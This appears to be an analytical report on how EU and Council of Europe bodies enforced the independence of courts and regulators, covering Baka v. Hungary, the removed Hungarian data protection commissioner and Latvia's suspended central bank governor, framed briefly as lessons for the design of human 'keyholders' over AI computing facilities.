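# How the EU and the Council of Europe have enforced the independence of courts and regulators, and what this means for AI keyholders

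## The European bodies that can act when a government captures a court or regulator

Judicial independence means that judges decide cases without instructions from the government and without fear of losing their posts over a ruling. Many countries extend similar protection to certain regulators, such as central banks and data protection authorities. In Europe, judicial independence rests on national constitutions and on treaties that let outside courts and committees judge a state's actions. Since 2010, governments in Hungary and Poland have removed or replaced judges and regulators who were legally protected from government interference. Where they succeeded, they captured the institution, gaining control of it while it remained legally independent. European bodies have responded with judgments, fines, frozen payments and many written opinions.

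In some proposals for AI governance, a keyholder is a person or body whose approval a large AI computing facility needs before it will run for a given purpose. The technology enforces this veto. A government that wanted the computing power could still dismiss, replace or bypass the keyholder, much as Hungarian and Polish governments did with judges. External anchoring is meant to guard against this by protecting the keyholder under foreign law, or by placing the keyholder or the key in another country. Europe has already tried the legal protection on officeholders whose own governments resisted it, using foreign courts whose judgments bind those governments.

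### The EU and the Council of Europe

Two organisations do this work, and newcomers often confuse them. The European Union has 27 member states. It makes law that national courts must apply, and it can withhold the large sums it pays its members from a common budget. The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, now has 46 members. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, and its court, the European Court of Human Rights (the Strasbourg court), makes the final decision on what the Convention means. Every EU state also belongs to the Council of Europe. According to the Council of Europe's *Member States*, Hungary joined in 1990 and Poland in 1991, so both governments answered to both organisations throughout.

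The Council of Europe is separate from two EU institutions with similar names: the European Council, where the heads of state or government of EU countries meet, and the Council of the EU (usually just "the Council"), where ministers from those countries vote.

The largest practical difference between the EU and the Council of Europe is that the EU can withhold money. *Hungary after Orbán?* (Maurice 2026), a paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, puts the amount the EU was holding back from Hungary in April 2026 at about €18 billion. The Council of Europe has no comparable funds to withhold. It offers legal expertise, round tables and training to states that struggle to carry out a judgment (Council of Europe, *The supervision process*).

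The two also differ in who can bring a case. A judge who loses her post can take her own government to the Strasbourg court, once she has tried the courts at home, because the Convention gives rights to individuals. She cannot sue that government in the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, where only the Commission (the EU's executive) or another member state can do so. She may complain to the Commission, but according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *About the General Court*, the Commission need not act on a complaint and nobody can sue it for declining.

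Eight bodies share the work, five in the EU and three in the Council of Europe.

| Body | Who can start a case | Who decides | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Justice (EU) | The Commission; another member state, after going to the Commission first; a national court with a question of EU law | 27 judges, one per state | Find that a state has broken EU law, which the state must then stop doing; order interim measures; impose fines |
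| General Court (EU) | A member state that contests a Commission decision; people and companies that contest EU acts affecting them | 54 judges, two per state | Annul the EU act |
| Commission (EU) | The Commission itself, with or without a complaint | 27 commissioners | Warn a state, sue it, propose a fine, collect unpaid fines, withhold some EU money |
| Council (EU) | In the Article 7 procedure, one third of the member states, the Parliament or the Commission | One minister per state | Declare a clear risk to EU values; suspend voting rights after the European Council has found a serious and persistent breach; withhold some EU money on a Commission proposal |
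| European Parliament (EU) | Its own members | Its own members | Propose an Article 7 procedure, give or refuse consent to its later steps, sue other EU institutions |
| Strasbourg court (Council of Europe) | A person, group or organisation that claims to be a victim; another state | 46 judges, one per state | Find a violation, award compensation, order interim measures |
| Committee of Ministers (Council of Europe) | Nobody needs to: every final Strasbourg judgment goes to it | One government representative per state | Press the state through decisions and resolutions; send the case back to the court |
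| Venice Commission (Council of Europe) | The state concerned, Council of Europe bodies, its Secretary General, the EU, authorised international organisations | Independent constitutional lawyers | Publish an opinion that binds nobody |

### How the powers work

The Commission ordinarily acts against a state by bringing an infringement action. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission first sends a letter of formal notice, to which the state may reply. If the Commission still sees a breach, it sends a reasoned opinion with a deadline, after which it may take the case to the Court of Justice. A first judgment normally carries no fine. To get one, the Commission must bring a second case and show that the state has not complied with the first judgment. The Court then sets a lump sum, a recurring penalty or both. The European Parliament's *Competences of the Court of Justice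 of the European Union* adds that the Court does so on the basis of a Commission proposal. These steps give a government that wants to delay plenty of time.

The Court can act more quickly under Article 279 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016), which lets it prescribe "any necessary interim measures" in a case before it. These measures bind the state while the main case is pending, and the Court has interpreted this power as allowing it to impose a daily fine until the state complies. If the state refuses to pay, the Commission can deduct the debt from EU money due to that state, which is called offsetting.

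For a long time it was unclear whether EU law covered how a country organises its courts. Since 2018 the Court of Justice has held that Article 19 of the EU treaty, which requires states to provide effective legal protection, also requires them to keep their courts independent. EU law explicitly requires some regulators, including central banks and data protection authorities, to be independent. In April 2026, in a case about a Hungarian law restricting the portrayal of homosexuality to minors, the Court went further and held that Article 2 of the treaty, which lists the EU's founding values, is a legal obligation in its own right that a state can breach. Only "manifest and particularly serious" breaches count (Wahl 2026, *Hungary*). The judgment came nine days after the government that had passed the law lost an election.

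National judges can also involve the Court of Justice. Any of them may ask it how to interpret a rule of EU law, and a court of last instance must ask. EU law takes precedence over national law, so a judge who has the answer can set aside a conflicting national rule without waiting for parliament to repeal it. But only an independent court may ask, so this route can fail if the government captures the courts.

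The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, reviews the EU's own acts rather than those of member states. Its role in the Hungarian and Polish cases was mainly to hear governments' challenges to Commission decisions that cost them money. Either side can appeal its rulings to the Court of Justice within two months, but only on points of law.

In the Council of Europe, a judgment of the Strasbourg court binds the state but leaves it to choose how to comply. The state files an action plan, and the Committee of Ministers supervises the case, mainly at four regular meetings a year, until it is satisfied. Applicants and NGOs can make written submissions. If a government refuses to comply, two thirds of the Committee can vote to ask the court whether the state has failed in its duty. If the court finds that it has, Article 46 of the Convention returns the case to the Committee "for consideration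 of the measures to be taken". The stronger sanctions are suspension and expulsion from the organisation. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, but it seems unlikely to do the same over the dismissal of a judge.

The Venice Commission cannot compel anyone, so its influence depends on other bodies acting on what it writes. It has 61 member states, 15 of them outside Europe, and according to its *Mandate and Founding Documents* it gives opinions on a particular country only on request. Of the 29 opinions listed on its *Hungary* page, 28 date from 2011 or later. The individuals who sit on the Commission may not take instructions, but each state chooses its own, and in mid-2026 Hungary's was still László Trócsányi, a former justice minister under Viktor Orbán.

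Few of these powers are self-executing, meaning able to take effect without the cooperation of the government they target. Offsetting, withholding money, suspending votes and annulling an EU act are self-executing, but they affect only money, votes or EU decisions. To get a dismissed judge reinstated, every European body needs somebody inside the country to act.

### The working parts of independence

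An institution's independence depends on who appoints its officeholders, whether their terms are fixed, how hard it is to remove them early, who controls its budget and what powers it has. A government can capture a court through any one of these while the statute still calls the court independent.

Capturing a court through appointments is the slowest method and perhaps the hardest to reverse. In Poland, the National Council of the Judiciary oversees the choice of judges, but the Court of Justice considers that the council was not lawfully set up. Maurice reports that about a third of serving Polish judges, and 60% of those on the Supreme Court, were appointed through it. None of them replaced anyone by force, and a new government cannot dismiss them all without doing something that looks very like the original interference with the courts.

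A fixed term protects its holder best when it can't be renewed, because a judge who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Even the EU's General Court falls short of this standard, because its judges serve renewable six-year terms and are nominated by their own governments, although an expert committee examines the candidates and all the member states appoint them jointly.

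Governments rarely remove judges or regulators by openly dismissing them. Parliament can instead lower the retirement age, or abolish the office and create a similar one under another name. Cutting the budget is even less visible, because a regulator without staff keeps its title and chairman but can't do its work. Parliament can also take away an institution's powers. In July 2026 Hungary's new parliament allowed the Constitutional Court to rule on its full range of subjects again and to elect its own president, powers it had lost under the previous majority.

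The same constitutional amendment brought back an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which ended the mandates of four of them from 1 September. So restoration, the steps a new government takes to undo capture, can involve the same methods as capture. A month earlier the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, had published criteria for replacing senior officeholders, drawn from European and international law. Whether the new majority followed them matters for judging its work, because a European standard that forbids shortening a judge's term still applies to judges who owe their seats to Orbán.

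### The governments

- May 2010: Viktor Orbán returns as Hungary's prime minister. His party, Fidesz, governs with a small ally, the KDNP, for the next 16 years.
- November 2015: the Law and Justice party takes office in Poland.
- October 2023: Law and Justice loses its majority, and in December Donald Tusk forms a government that promises to restore the rule of law.
- 12 April 2026: the Tisza party of Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz member, wins the Hungarian election. Orbán concedes the same night.
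- 9 May 2026: Magyar becomes prime minister.
- 13 July 2026: parliament adopts the 17th amendment to Hungary's constitution, which also removes President Tamás Sulyok, an appointee of the Fidesz era.
- 11 August 2026: parliament elects András Baka, once a judge at the Strasbourg court, as President.

Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats in the final count, as Reuters' *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026) reported on 18 April. Fidesz and its ally kept 52 and the radical right Our Homeland took 6, on a record turnout of 79.6%, according to bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026). A party with 133 votes can amend the constitution and some 60 special laws on how the main state institutions work, according to Pieńkowski's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026), so Tisza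 can do this alone.

Tusk never had such a majority. He also faced presidents aligned with Law and Justice, first Andrzej Duda and then Karol Nawrocki, who could veto his bills, and a Constitutional Tribunal that his opponents had filled. Any difference in what European pressure achieved in the two countries after their old governments fell may therefore be due as much to seats in parliament as to decisions made in Brussels, Luxembourg or Strasbourg.

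### Judging whether enforcement worked

A ruling against a government can establish that it broke the law and still change nothing at the judge's former court. The simplest test of a case is whether the officeholder got the post back. Compensation is a lesser result, because the successor stays and the next judge sees that acting independently can lead to removal.

Whether an institution has recovered is harder to settle than whether an officeholder has returned, and either can happen without the other. Gábor Spuller, a legal adviser whose analysis of the Hungarian reforms Wahl summarises, wants the Commission to check whether institutional independence is being rebuilt on transparent and accountable foundations, as well as whether violations have stopped. In Poland, the Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that the Constitutional Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court, and the Tribunal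 remained unreformed in April 2026, more than two years into Tusk's government.

Enforcement time should be measured from the day of the government's act, because that is when the harm begins, though lawyers tend to count from the day somebody files a case. A case before the General Court alone takes about 20 months on average, and an infringement action that ends in a fine requires a warning stage and two judgments. An officeholder's six-year term can end before the second judgment.

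Fines come out of the national treasury, and freezing funds deprives towns, universities and companies of money, while the ministers responsible pay nothing themselves. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* partly accounts for this by requiring the Council to consider the consequences for people and companies when it suspends a state's rights under Article 7. Debts can also pass to a new government. Hungary had been incurring a fine of €1 million a day since 2024 for ignoring a judgment on asylum, and Magyar's government inherited the debt.

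The last question is whether compliance came before or after a change of government. Even when a repair had to wait for an election, outside pressure may have helped to bring it about. Magyar campaigned partly on unlocking EU funds, and he took office with a strong financial reason to move quickly. Compliance under the old government, meanwhile, may change little. When the Commission released Poland's frozen money in 2024, it relied mainly on the Tusk government's action plan but also on remedial measures that Law and Justice had already adopted, and the captured bodies were still in place two years later.

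## Baka v. Hungary: a chief judge removed early and a judgment that did not reinstate him

András Baka had spent 17 years as Hungary's judge at the Strasbourg court when parliament elected him President of the Supreme Court on 22 June 2009 for a six-year term. The post also made him head of the National Council of Justice, which ran the country's courts, and the law required him to give an opinion on every bill that affected the judiciary. He lost both positions on 1 January 2012, three and a half years early. He took Hungary to the Strasbourg court and won, but he did not get the post back.

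### The removal

According to the European Court of Human Rights' final judgment, *Case of Baka v. Hungary* (2016), Baka began objecting to the new Fidesz majority's plans in February 2011. He thought a bill annulling convictions from the riots of 2006 interfered with judges' freedom to assess evidence. In April he asked the prime minister to stop a cut in judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, which would force out 274 of them, about a tenth of the total. In August he became the first Supreme Court president to challenge a law before the Constitutional Court, which later struck down the criminal procedure provisions he had challenged. On 3 November he told parliament that its plan to put the courts under the president of a new National Judicial Office would create a power without parallel in contemporary Europe.

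For most of that year the government and its party had said he would stay. Gergely Gulyás, a Fidesz member of parliament, said on the radio in April that only the court's name would change, from Supreme Court to Kúria, its historical name. In July the government assured the Venice Commission that it would not use the new constitution's transitional rules to unduly cut short terms of office. As late as 19 October a state secretary said on television that the courts bill would give no legal ground for replacing the chief justice.

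The promises lasted less than three weeks after the November speech. On 9 November an amendment to the courts bill required any president of the Kúria to have served at least five years as a judge in Hungary. Baka's years in Strasbourg did not count, so he could not stand for his own job. Between 19 and 23 November members of parliament, including Gulyás, tabled proposals to end Baka's term and require the election of a Kúria president by the end of the year. Parliament adopted most of the package on 28 November, elected Péter Darák on 13 December and passed the last part on 30 December. Baka stayed on as a judge and headed one of the Kúria's civil divisions. He lost the president's salary and the benefits for former presidents, which parliament repealed.

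### A removal that no Hungarian court could review

Under the Hungarian statute in force when Baka took office, a court president could be dismissed only for proven incompetence and could contest the decision before a special tribunal for judges within fifteen days. Because Parliament ended Baka's term through legislation, there was no dismissal decision for the tribunal to review. Parliament included the early end of his term in the new act on the courts and again in the Transitional Provisions of the new constitution, which ranked as constitutional law.

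The case of Baka's vice-president suggests how a domestic hearing might have gone for Baka. Parliament had ended the vice-president's term by statute alone, so he could complain to the Constitutional Court. The court rejected his complaint in March 2013 by eight votes to seven, holding that the reorganisation of the courts justified his removal.

Parliament also closed off the remaining ways to challenge Baka's removal within Hungary. At the end of 2012 the Constitutional Court annulled some of the Transitional Provisions because they were not transitional. A few months later parliament moved the clause that had removed Baka into the main text of the constitution and limited the Constitutional Court to checking whether future amendments had followed the correct procedure. Hungarian law allowed a two-thirds majority to do all of this.

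### What the Strasbourg court decided

Baka applied to Strasbourg on 14 March 2012. A Chamber of seven judges found unanimously in his favour on 27 May 2014. The government asked for a rehearing before the Grand Chamber of 17 judges, which also found in his favour on 23 June 2016. Both judgments found violations of Article 6 of the Convention, which guarantees access to a court, and Article 10, which protects freedom of expression.

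The government argued that a Supreme Court president could not rely on Article 6 at all. The Strasbourg court applied the test from *Vilho Eskelinen and Others v. Finland* (2007), which presumes that Article 6 covers disputes between a state and its officials. To rebut this presumption, the state must show that its law expressly barred people in that post from going to court and that objective reasons in the state's interest justified the bar. Showing that the official exercises public power is not enough.

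The government replied that Hungarian law had barred Baka from court, since a constitutional provision had ended his term and no court could review that provision. It argued that a legislature could not reasonably be expected to spell out an obvious exclusion. This was probably its best argument, because a constitution is part of domestic law. The Chamber answered that the measure had made access to a court impossible in practice, and that this differed from an express exclusion.

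The Grand Chamber went further and looked at the law as it stood before parliament acted against Baka. It reasoned that otherwise a state could remove an official and deny him a court in a single provision, then cite that provision as proof that he had never had a right to go to court. It also doubted that a law aimed at one person was compatible with the rule of law. Before 2012, Hungarian law had expressly allowed dismissed court presidents to challenge their dismissal before a tribunal. The government therefore could not show that the law expressly barred Baka from court, and the Grand Chamber did not need to ask whether such a bar would have been justified. Nobody disputed that no court had examined the removal, so the Grand Chamber found a violation of his right of access to a court.

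A violation of freedom of expression was harder to establish, because the Convention gives nobody a right to hold a public post. Baka had to show that he was removed because of what he had said. No Hungarian court had examined the reasons for his removal, so the Strasbourg judges relied on the order of events. Baka had been promised that he would stay, but proposals to remove him followed his November speech. The judges found that this was prima facie evidence for his claim, which moved the burden of proof to the government, since only the government knew why it had acted.

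The government said that Baka's job had ceased to exist, since the head of the Kúria would no longer run the courts. The Grand Chamber disagreed, reasoning that running the courts had been added to the presidency of the Supreme Court, and that a person fit to do both jobs was presumably fit to do one. The Kúria's main new task, reviewing local government regulations, did not change the institution enough to require a new president. The government also claimed to be protecting the authority and impartiality of the judiciary. The court held that a state cannot invoke judicial independence to end a court president's term for reasons that are not set out in law and do not relate to incompetence or misconduct. It added that Baka had a duty to comment on the reforms, and that his removal must have had a chilling effect, discouraging other judges from speaking.

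The court found each violation by fifteen votes to two. The dissenters, Aleš Pejchal and Krzysztof Wojtyczek, also voted against the award of money. Judges Pinto de Albuquerque and Dedov, who were in the majority, wrote in a joint opinion that the court had in effect overridden a clause of a national constitution without explaining where it got the power to do so. The judgment also left alone the powers that made the post worth taking. Court presidents in Central and Eastern Europe tend to have broad powers over other judges, so a government that replaces one of them gains influence over many.

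### Money instead of the post

Baka claimed €742,520 for lost salary and benefits, €20,000 for distress and damage to his reputation, and €180,870.70 for legal costs. The Grand Chamber awarded him €70,000 for all damage and €30,000 for costs, payable within three months. The €70,000 was not far above the €59,319 in lost salary that the government did not dispute. The total was about a tenth of what he had claimed, and it was owed by the Hungarian state, not by the politicians who had submitted the proposals.

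The Grand Chamber did not order Hungary to reinstate Baka, who had claimed only money as redress. His term would have ended by then, on 22 June 2015, five days after the Grand Chamber's hearing and a year and a day before its judgment. When the Chamber ruled for him, nearly thirteen months of the term remained, but the government's request for a rehearing kept that ruling from becoming final. Reinstating him would also have meant removing a sitting chief judge, because parliament had elected Darák under a constitution that gave the Kúria's president a nine-year term.

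The court's limited powers matter at least as much. Under Article 41 of the Convention, it can award money where national law cannot fully repair the harm, but it normally leaves other remedies to the state. In Baka's case, it found that Hungary had denied him a hearing and punished him for his speech, but neither finding established a right to the presidency.

The court has occasionally gone further. In *Oleksandr Volkov v. Ukraine* (2013) it ordered Ukraine to reinstate a Supreme Court judge whom parliament had dismissed. Volkov returned to the bench in early 2015, two years after the judgment and about a year after Viktor Yanukovych, who was president when Volkov was dismissed, fled the country.

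### Ten years before the Committee of Ministers

A Strasbourg judgment can also require general measures, meaning changes that prevent the same violation from happening to others. In Hungary's case, parliament had to give an independent court oversight of any decision to remove the Kúria's president, and the state had to protect judges who speak publicly about the justice system. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *NGO communication under Rule 9(2)* (2026), a submission to the Committee of Ministers, argued that this required only legislation, not complex reform.

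The Committee has supervised the case since 2016. Amnesty International Hungary's *The looming shadow of the Baka v. Hungary case* (2020) reports that in October 2020 the Committee refused to close the file and asked for an updated action plan. Hungary argued that little needed fixing. In March 2021 its justice minister told the Committee that the measures criticised in the judgment had all come from a one-time constitutional reform, according to a Committee text on Lexploria, a legal research site. This did not answer the court's objection that parliament could remove a chief judge without review by a court, which parliament could still do.

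In March 2022 the Committee adopted an interim resolution, a formal reproach to a state for not complying. It told Hungary to make the removal of the Kúria's president subject to effective oversight by an independent judicial body, and to send a new action plan by 30 September (Daily News Hungary, *EU court ruling not implemented in Hungary*; the ruling actually came from the Strasbourg court, which is not an EU court). The Committee also wanted Hungary to evaluate its laws on the status of judges and their safeguards against undue interference (Amnesty International Hungary, 2026). A year later the case was on the Committee's agenda for the sixth time, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2023) described six years of continuous inertia.

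Hungary passed a judicial reform in May 2023 to meet undertakings to the EU, which was withholding money. The reform changed who could become president of the Kúria and how parliament elected that person, but it left the removal procedure alone and added no remedy. *Baka v. Hungary*, a briefing by the European Implementation Network, which follows the execution of Strasbourg judgments, called the reform a missed chance to carry out the Baka judgment. In *The honouring of membership obligations to the Council of Europe by Hungary*, Kross and Papandreou (2025), rapporteurs for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, welcomed the reform because it strengthened the self-government of the judiciary, but they still called on Hungary to execute the judgment in full. The government had resisted the Committee for years, yet it was evidently able to legislate on the courts when money was at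 stake, and it left out the change that only the Committee was pressing for.

In March 2025 the Committee urged high-level consultations during that year and invited the responsible Hungarian minister to its June 2026 meeting. The government sent an action plan on 27 March 2026, sixteen days before the election it lost. The plan mentioned a draft amendment, but the Hungarian Helsinki Committee could not tell whether the draft covered the removal procedure, judges' freedom of expression or both. As far as the organisation knew, the National Judicial Council, which represents the judges, had taken no part in the drafting. By then the Committee of Ministers had adopted nine decisions on the case, counting the interim resolution, and parliament had still not amended the relevant laws.

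Judges meanwhile had new reasons to keep quiet. In a speech on 15 March 2025, Orbán spoke of bugs that had survived the winter and promised to dismantle a network that he said had bought judges, politicians and journalists. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee describes the case of András Kovács, who headed a panel of judges at the Kúria. After the panel ruled against the government in politically sensitive cases, a change to the court's case allocation rules dissolved it from January 2024. The president of the Kúria banned Kovács from publishing a study he had written of the change. In November 2024 the president suspended Kovács's powers as head of a panel for two years, citing his public criticism of the allocation system.

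Kovács sued in Budapest. The regional court declared the suspension void in March 2025 and the court of appeal agreed in June, holding that the rule against removing judges also protected heads of panels. The Kúria's president gave up his last appeal in November, and Kovács became acting head of a panel again. Hungarian courts had put him back within about a year, which Strasbourg could not do for Baka in four and a half years. They could do so because the president had used an administrative measure, which a judge could annul. Both rulings came while Orbán was still in power, which also shows that not every court had been captured.

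The Committee of Ministers had one stronger instrument, sending the case back to the court under Article 46(4) of the Convention, but did not use it against Hungary. It did so against Turkey in February 2022 over Osman Kavala, a Turkish philanthropist detained since 2017. The court had found that Turkey was holding him without reasonable suspicion and in order to silence him, and had called for his immediate release. In April 2022 an Istanbul court sentenced him to life imprisonment. In July the Grand Chamber ruled that Turkey had failed in its duty to comply, and the case went back to the Committee. The Committee was still examining measures concerning Kavala personally in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Cases examined at 1563rd meeting (HR) from 9-11 June 2026* (2026). Since the second judgment did not free Kavala, a second judgment against Hungary would probably not have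 led Orbán's government to amend a law on court presidents.

Baka's case was also on the list for that June meeting, a month after Magyar took office. The Committee adopted only one interim resolution there, against Azerbaijan, according to the Council of Europe's *Implementing the European Court's judgments* (2026).

### From removed judge to President of Hungary

On 11 August 2026 parliament elected Baka President of Hungary by 140 votes to 6. Fidesz boycotted the secret ballot, according to ABC News' *Hungary’s Parliament taps András Baka as president as part of Orbán-era purge* (2026). He took office on 19 August. The role is largely ceremonial, though the President can return bills to parliament or refer them to the Constitutional Court.

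Baka's appointment as Hungary's president did not enforce the judgment. The Strasbourg court had not ordered Hungary to give him any office, and the measures the Committee of Ministers was pressing for concerned the law on judges. The presidency is also a different job from the one he lost more than fourteen years earlier. Magyar does not seem to have set out to make amends either. *Hungary's parliament approves Orbán-critic and former judge András Baka as president* (Szekely and Blackburn, 2026) reports that he first offered the nomination to Judit Polgár, the chess player, who declined. Baka may not serve a full term, because Magyar has indicated that the President would leave once Hungary has a new constitution, which he expects to take a year to a year and a half to write.

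The judgment probably helped make him a candidate. Bulcsu Zsiga, an analyst at the Centre for Fair Political Analysis, saw symbolic meaning in the choice of a man who had pursued his case to the end to prove that his treatment broke European norms. An official finding that the old government had punished a judge for speaking is useful to its successor. But the finding dated from 2016, and it had no effect on Baka's career until an election changed the government.

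The vacancy arose because Parliament had cut short the term of Baka's predecessor by constitutional amendment, much as it had cut short Baka's own term as chief judge. Pester Lloyd's *Der Richter, der Ungarn in Straßburg besiegte* (2026), a profile published on the day of his nomination, observed that choosing him raised the most uncomfortable of questions for the new majority. In June, Baka had told Euronews (2026) that it was a misunderstanding to think a two-thirds majority could do whatever it liked. In July he defended the amendment. He said that such measures have no place in a country under the rule of law, but that Hungary had become a captured state, and officials like the President were there to help the old system survive an electoral defeat. He may be right about Hungary, but any new majority that believes its predecessor captured the state could make the same argument, and the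 2016 judgment contains no such exception for court presidents.

Enforcing the judgment in the strict sense still requires a law that would let a removed president of the Kúria challenge the removal in court. Hungary had no such law in April 2026. The new government had less reason to pass one quickly than its regard for Baka might suggest, because the law would first have protected the president whom Orbán's majority elected in 2020 over the judges' council's protest. Under the constitution that ended Baka's term, parliament elects the head of the Kúria on the proposal of the President of the Republic.

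## A data protection commissioner, a central bank governor and a radio licence

Baka could argue only from his rights to a hearing and to free speech. Some regulators have a stronger position because EU law requires their independence. A directive of 1995 required data protection authorities to act "with complete independence". The EU treaties forbid central banks to take instructions from governments and limit the grounds on which a country may dismiss its governor. Visegrad Insight's *Orbán Lost Licence to Silence Hungarian Media* (2026) points out that EU law also requires independent media regulators. EU law also sets rules for how national authorities allocate radio frequencies.

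The Court of Justice applied these rules against Hungary in 2014, Latvia in 2019 and Hungary again in 2026. The three cases involved quite different government actions, and the court had a stronger remedy in the Latvian case than in the Hungarian ones.

### The commissioner whose office Hungary abolished

András Jóri became Hungary's data protection commissioner in September 2008, after parliament elected him to a six-year term. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*, he ran high-profile investigations into the government's handling of personal data. In July 2011 parliament adopted a law that replaced his office with a new authority. The Transitional Provisions of the new constitution, which also removed Baka, ended Jóri's term on 31 December 2011, two years and nine months early. The President then appointed Attila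 Péterfalvi, the prime minister's nominee, to head the new authority for nine years.

Under existing Hungarian law, a commissioner's term could end early if he died, resigned, or was removed by a two-thirds vote of parliament for a conflict of interest, more than 90 days of incapacity, or faults such as neglecting his duties or committing a crime. Hungary used none of these grounds.

The Commission sent its first letter on 17 January 2012, less than three weeks after Jóri left. It objected to his removal and to the new law, which in its view gave the President and the prime minister too many ways to dismiss his replacement, Péterfalvi. Hungary amended the law in early April but refused to reverse Jóri's removal, so the Commission sued in June. The amendment the Commission had sought made Péterfalvi harder to remove, and Hungary argued in court that it could not bring Jóri back without violating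 Péterfalvi's independence.

In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the main dispute was over what "complete independence" covers. Hungary argued that the phrase protects an authority from instructions while it works, but leaves the state free to redesign the office and choose who runs it. This reading was plausible, since the directive fixed neither the authority's structure nor the length of a term.

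The court had already read the phrase more broadly. In a German case in 2010, it held that the mere risk of political influence through state supervision was enough for a breach. Austria lost in 2012 because its authority was formally part of the civil service, which could make it look partial (Peers, 2014). In Jóri's case the court extended this reasoning to the term of office. A commissioner who knows that the government can end his term early may begin to decide as the government would like without being told to, which the court called "prior compliance". A state may choose the length of the term, but it must then let the commissioner serve it in full unless one of the legal grounds for early removal applies.

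Hungary objected that this reasoning would also forbid renewable terms, since the hope of reappointment can have the same effect. The objection is a good one, but the court did not answer it. The EU allows its own data protection supervisor to be reappointed.

Reorganising the office did not excuse the removal either. The new authority had essentially the same tasks as the old one and took over its open files, so Hungary could have reorganised the office and still let Jóri finish his term. The clause that removed him was part of the constitution, but a state cannot rely on its own constitution to justify a breach of EU law. In Baka's case, the Strasbourg judges needed a much longer argument to overcome the same objection.

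On 8 April 2014 the court declared that Hungary had broken EU law and ordered it to pay the Commission's costs. It did not say what should happen to Jóri. Hungary had asked the court to reject the case, arguing that the only way to remedy Jóri's dismissal was to dismiss Péterfalvi, which would also be unlawful. The court replied that this kind of action does not cover the steps needed to comply with a judgment. It also refused to rule that Péterfalvi's term was unaffected.

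Privacy Laws & Business took that refusal to imply that Hungary should reinstate Jóri, who had almost six months of his term left. Hungary compensated him instead, as it later compensated Baka, and Péterfalvi kept the post. The Commission would have needed a second action to seek more than compensation, and Jóri's term would have ended long before a ruling.

### A governor's right to sue in Luxembourg

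Unlike Jóri, the governor of a national central bank can challenge his removal directly before the Court of Justice, without having to persuade the Commission to act for him. Article 14.2 of the Statute of the European System of Central Banks, a protocol to the EU treaties, gives governors a term of at least five years. A country may relieve its governor from office only if he no longer meets the conditions for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct. The governor or the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB) has two months to challenge the decision.

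The central bank governors of euro countries also sit on the Governing Council, which sets monetary policy for the whole currency area. A government that could dismiss its governor at will would gain influence over one of the people who set that policy. The clause entered the treaties in 1993, but no case on it reached judgment for 25 years (Smits, 2020, *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice*).

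In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office arrested Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the Bank of Latvia, on suspicion of taking a bribe to help Trasta Komercbanka, a private bank that had since lost its licence. When the office released him on 19 February, it banned him from performing his duties and from leaving the country without permission. A Riga court dismissed his challenge within four days. He applied to the Court of Justice on 16 March, and the ECB did the same three weeks later.

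Latvia argued that it had only suspended him, that only Parliament could dismiss a governor, and that the vice-governor, who had the same guarantees of independence, could do the job in the meantime. The court nevertheless treated the ban as a removal from office, because even a temporary ban puts pressure on a governor, especially if the authorities can lift it depending on how he behaves. A government could also issue one temporary ban after another to avoid review. Latvian law allowed the ban to last 22 months, possibly until the end of his term.

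The suspension left Latvia without a vote at the ECB's policy meetings, according to Reuters' *Latvia violated EU law in removing ECB policymaker, court rules*. On 20 July 2018 the court's vice-president ordered Latvia, as an interim measure, to let Rimšēvičs appoint an alternate to the Governing Council. The final judgment came on 26 February 2019, a year and a week after the suspension, whereas Jóri had waited more than two years for his.

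### Why the court annulled the ban

Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the judges before they ruled, had recommended a declaration like the one in Jóri's case. The court normally annuls only the acts of EU bodies, and Rimšēvičs and the ECB had asked only for declarations. Kokott explained that annulment would let Rimšēvičs resume work at once, while a declaration would leave the next step to Latvia.

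The judges chose annulment partly because Article 14.2 is worded like the treaty article under which people challenge EU acts. Both let the person affected sue, set a two-month deadline and allow a challenge for infringement of the treaties. The judges also considered the clause's purpose, which is to protect governors from national authorities. A declaration would have depended on those authorities to carry it out. The judges accepted that annulment departed from the usual division of work between national and EU courts, and justified it by the governor's double role as a national official and a member of an EU decision-making body. Tridimas and Lonardo, in *When can a national measure be annulled by the ECJ?*, call the judgment bold.

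After the declaration in Jóri's case, Hungary's new authority and its new head stayed in place, and Hungary decided how to comply. Annulment is self-executing, so the ban on Rimšēvičs lost its legal force without any Latvian official having to revoke it. A government willing to defy the court could still have had police keep him out of the building, but Latvia did not, and he was still governor when his trial opened in November 2019.

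### The evidence, and the conviction that followed

The ECB, Kokott and the judges also disagreed about how much a state must prove before it suspends a governor. The ECB wanted a conviction by an independent court, unless circumstances were exceptional. Kokott would have accepted either a court judgment on the merits or "specific tangible evidence", according to Agence Europe's *Latvia has not revealed actual facts leading to suspension of governor*. The judges set a lower standard, requiring "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct, and accepted that suspending a governor may be necessary to stop him obstructing an investigation.

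Latvia did not meet even this standard. According to the CJEU's *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019), Latvia's written pleadings contained no prima facie evidence of bribery. At the hearing, the court's president asked for the documents behind the suspension, but those Latvia then sent contained no such evidence either. The court annulled the ban on the governor performing his duties but did not interfere with the criminal investigation.

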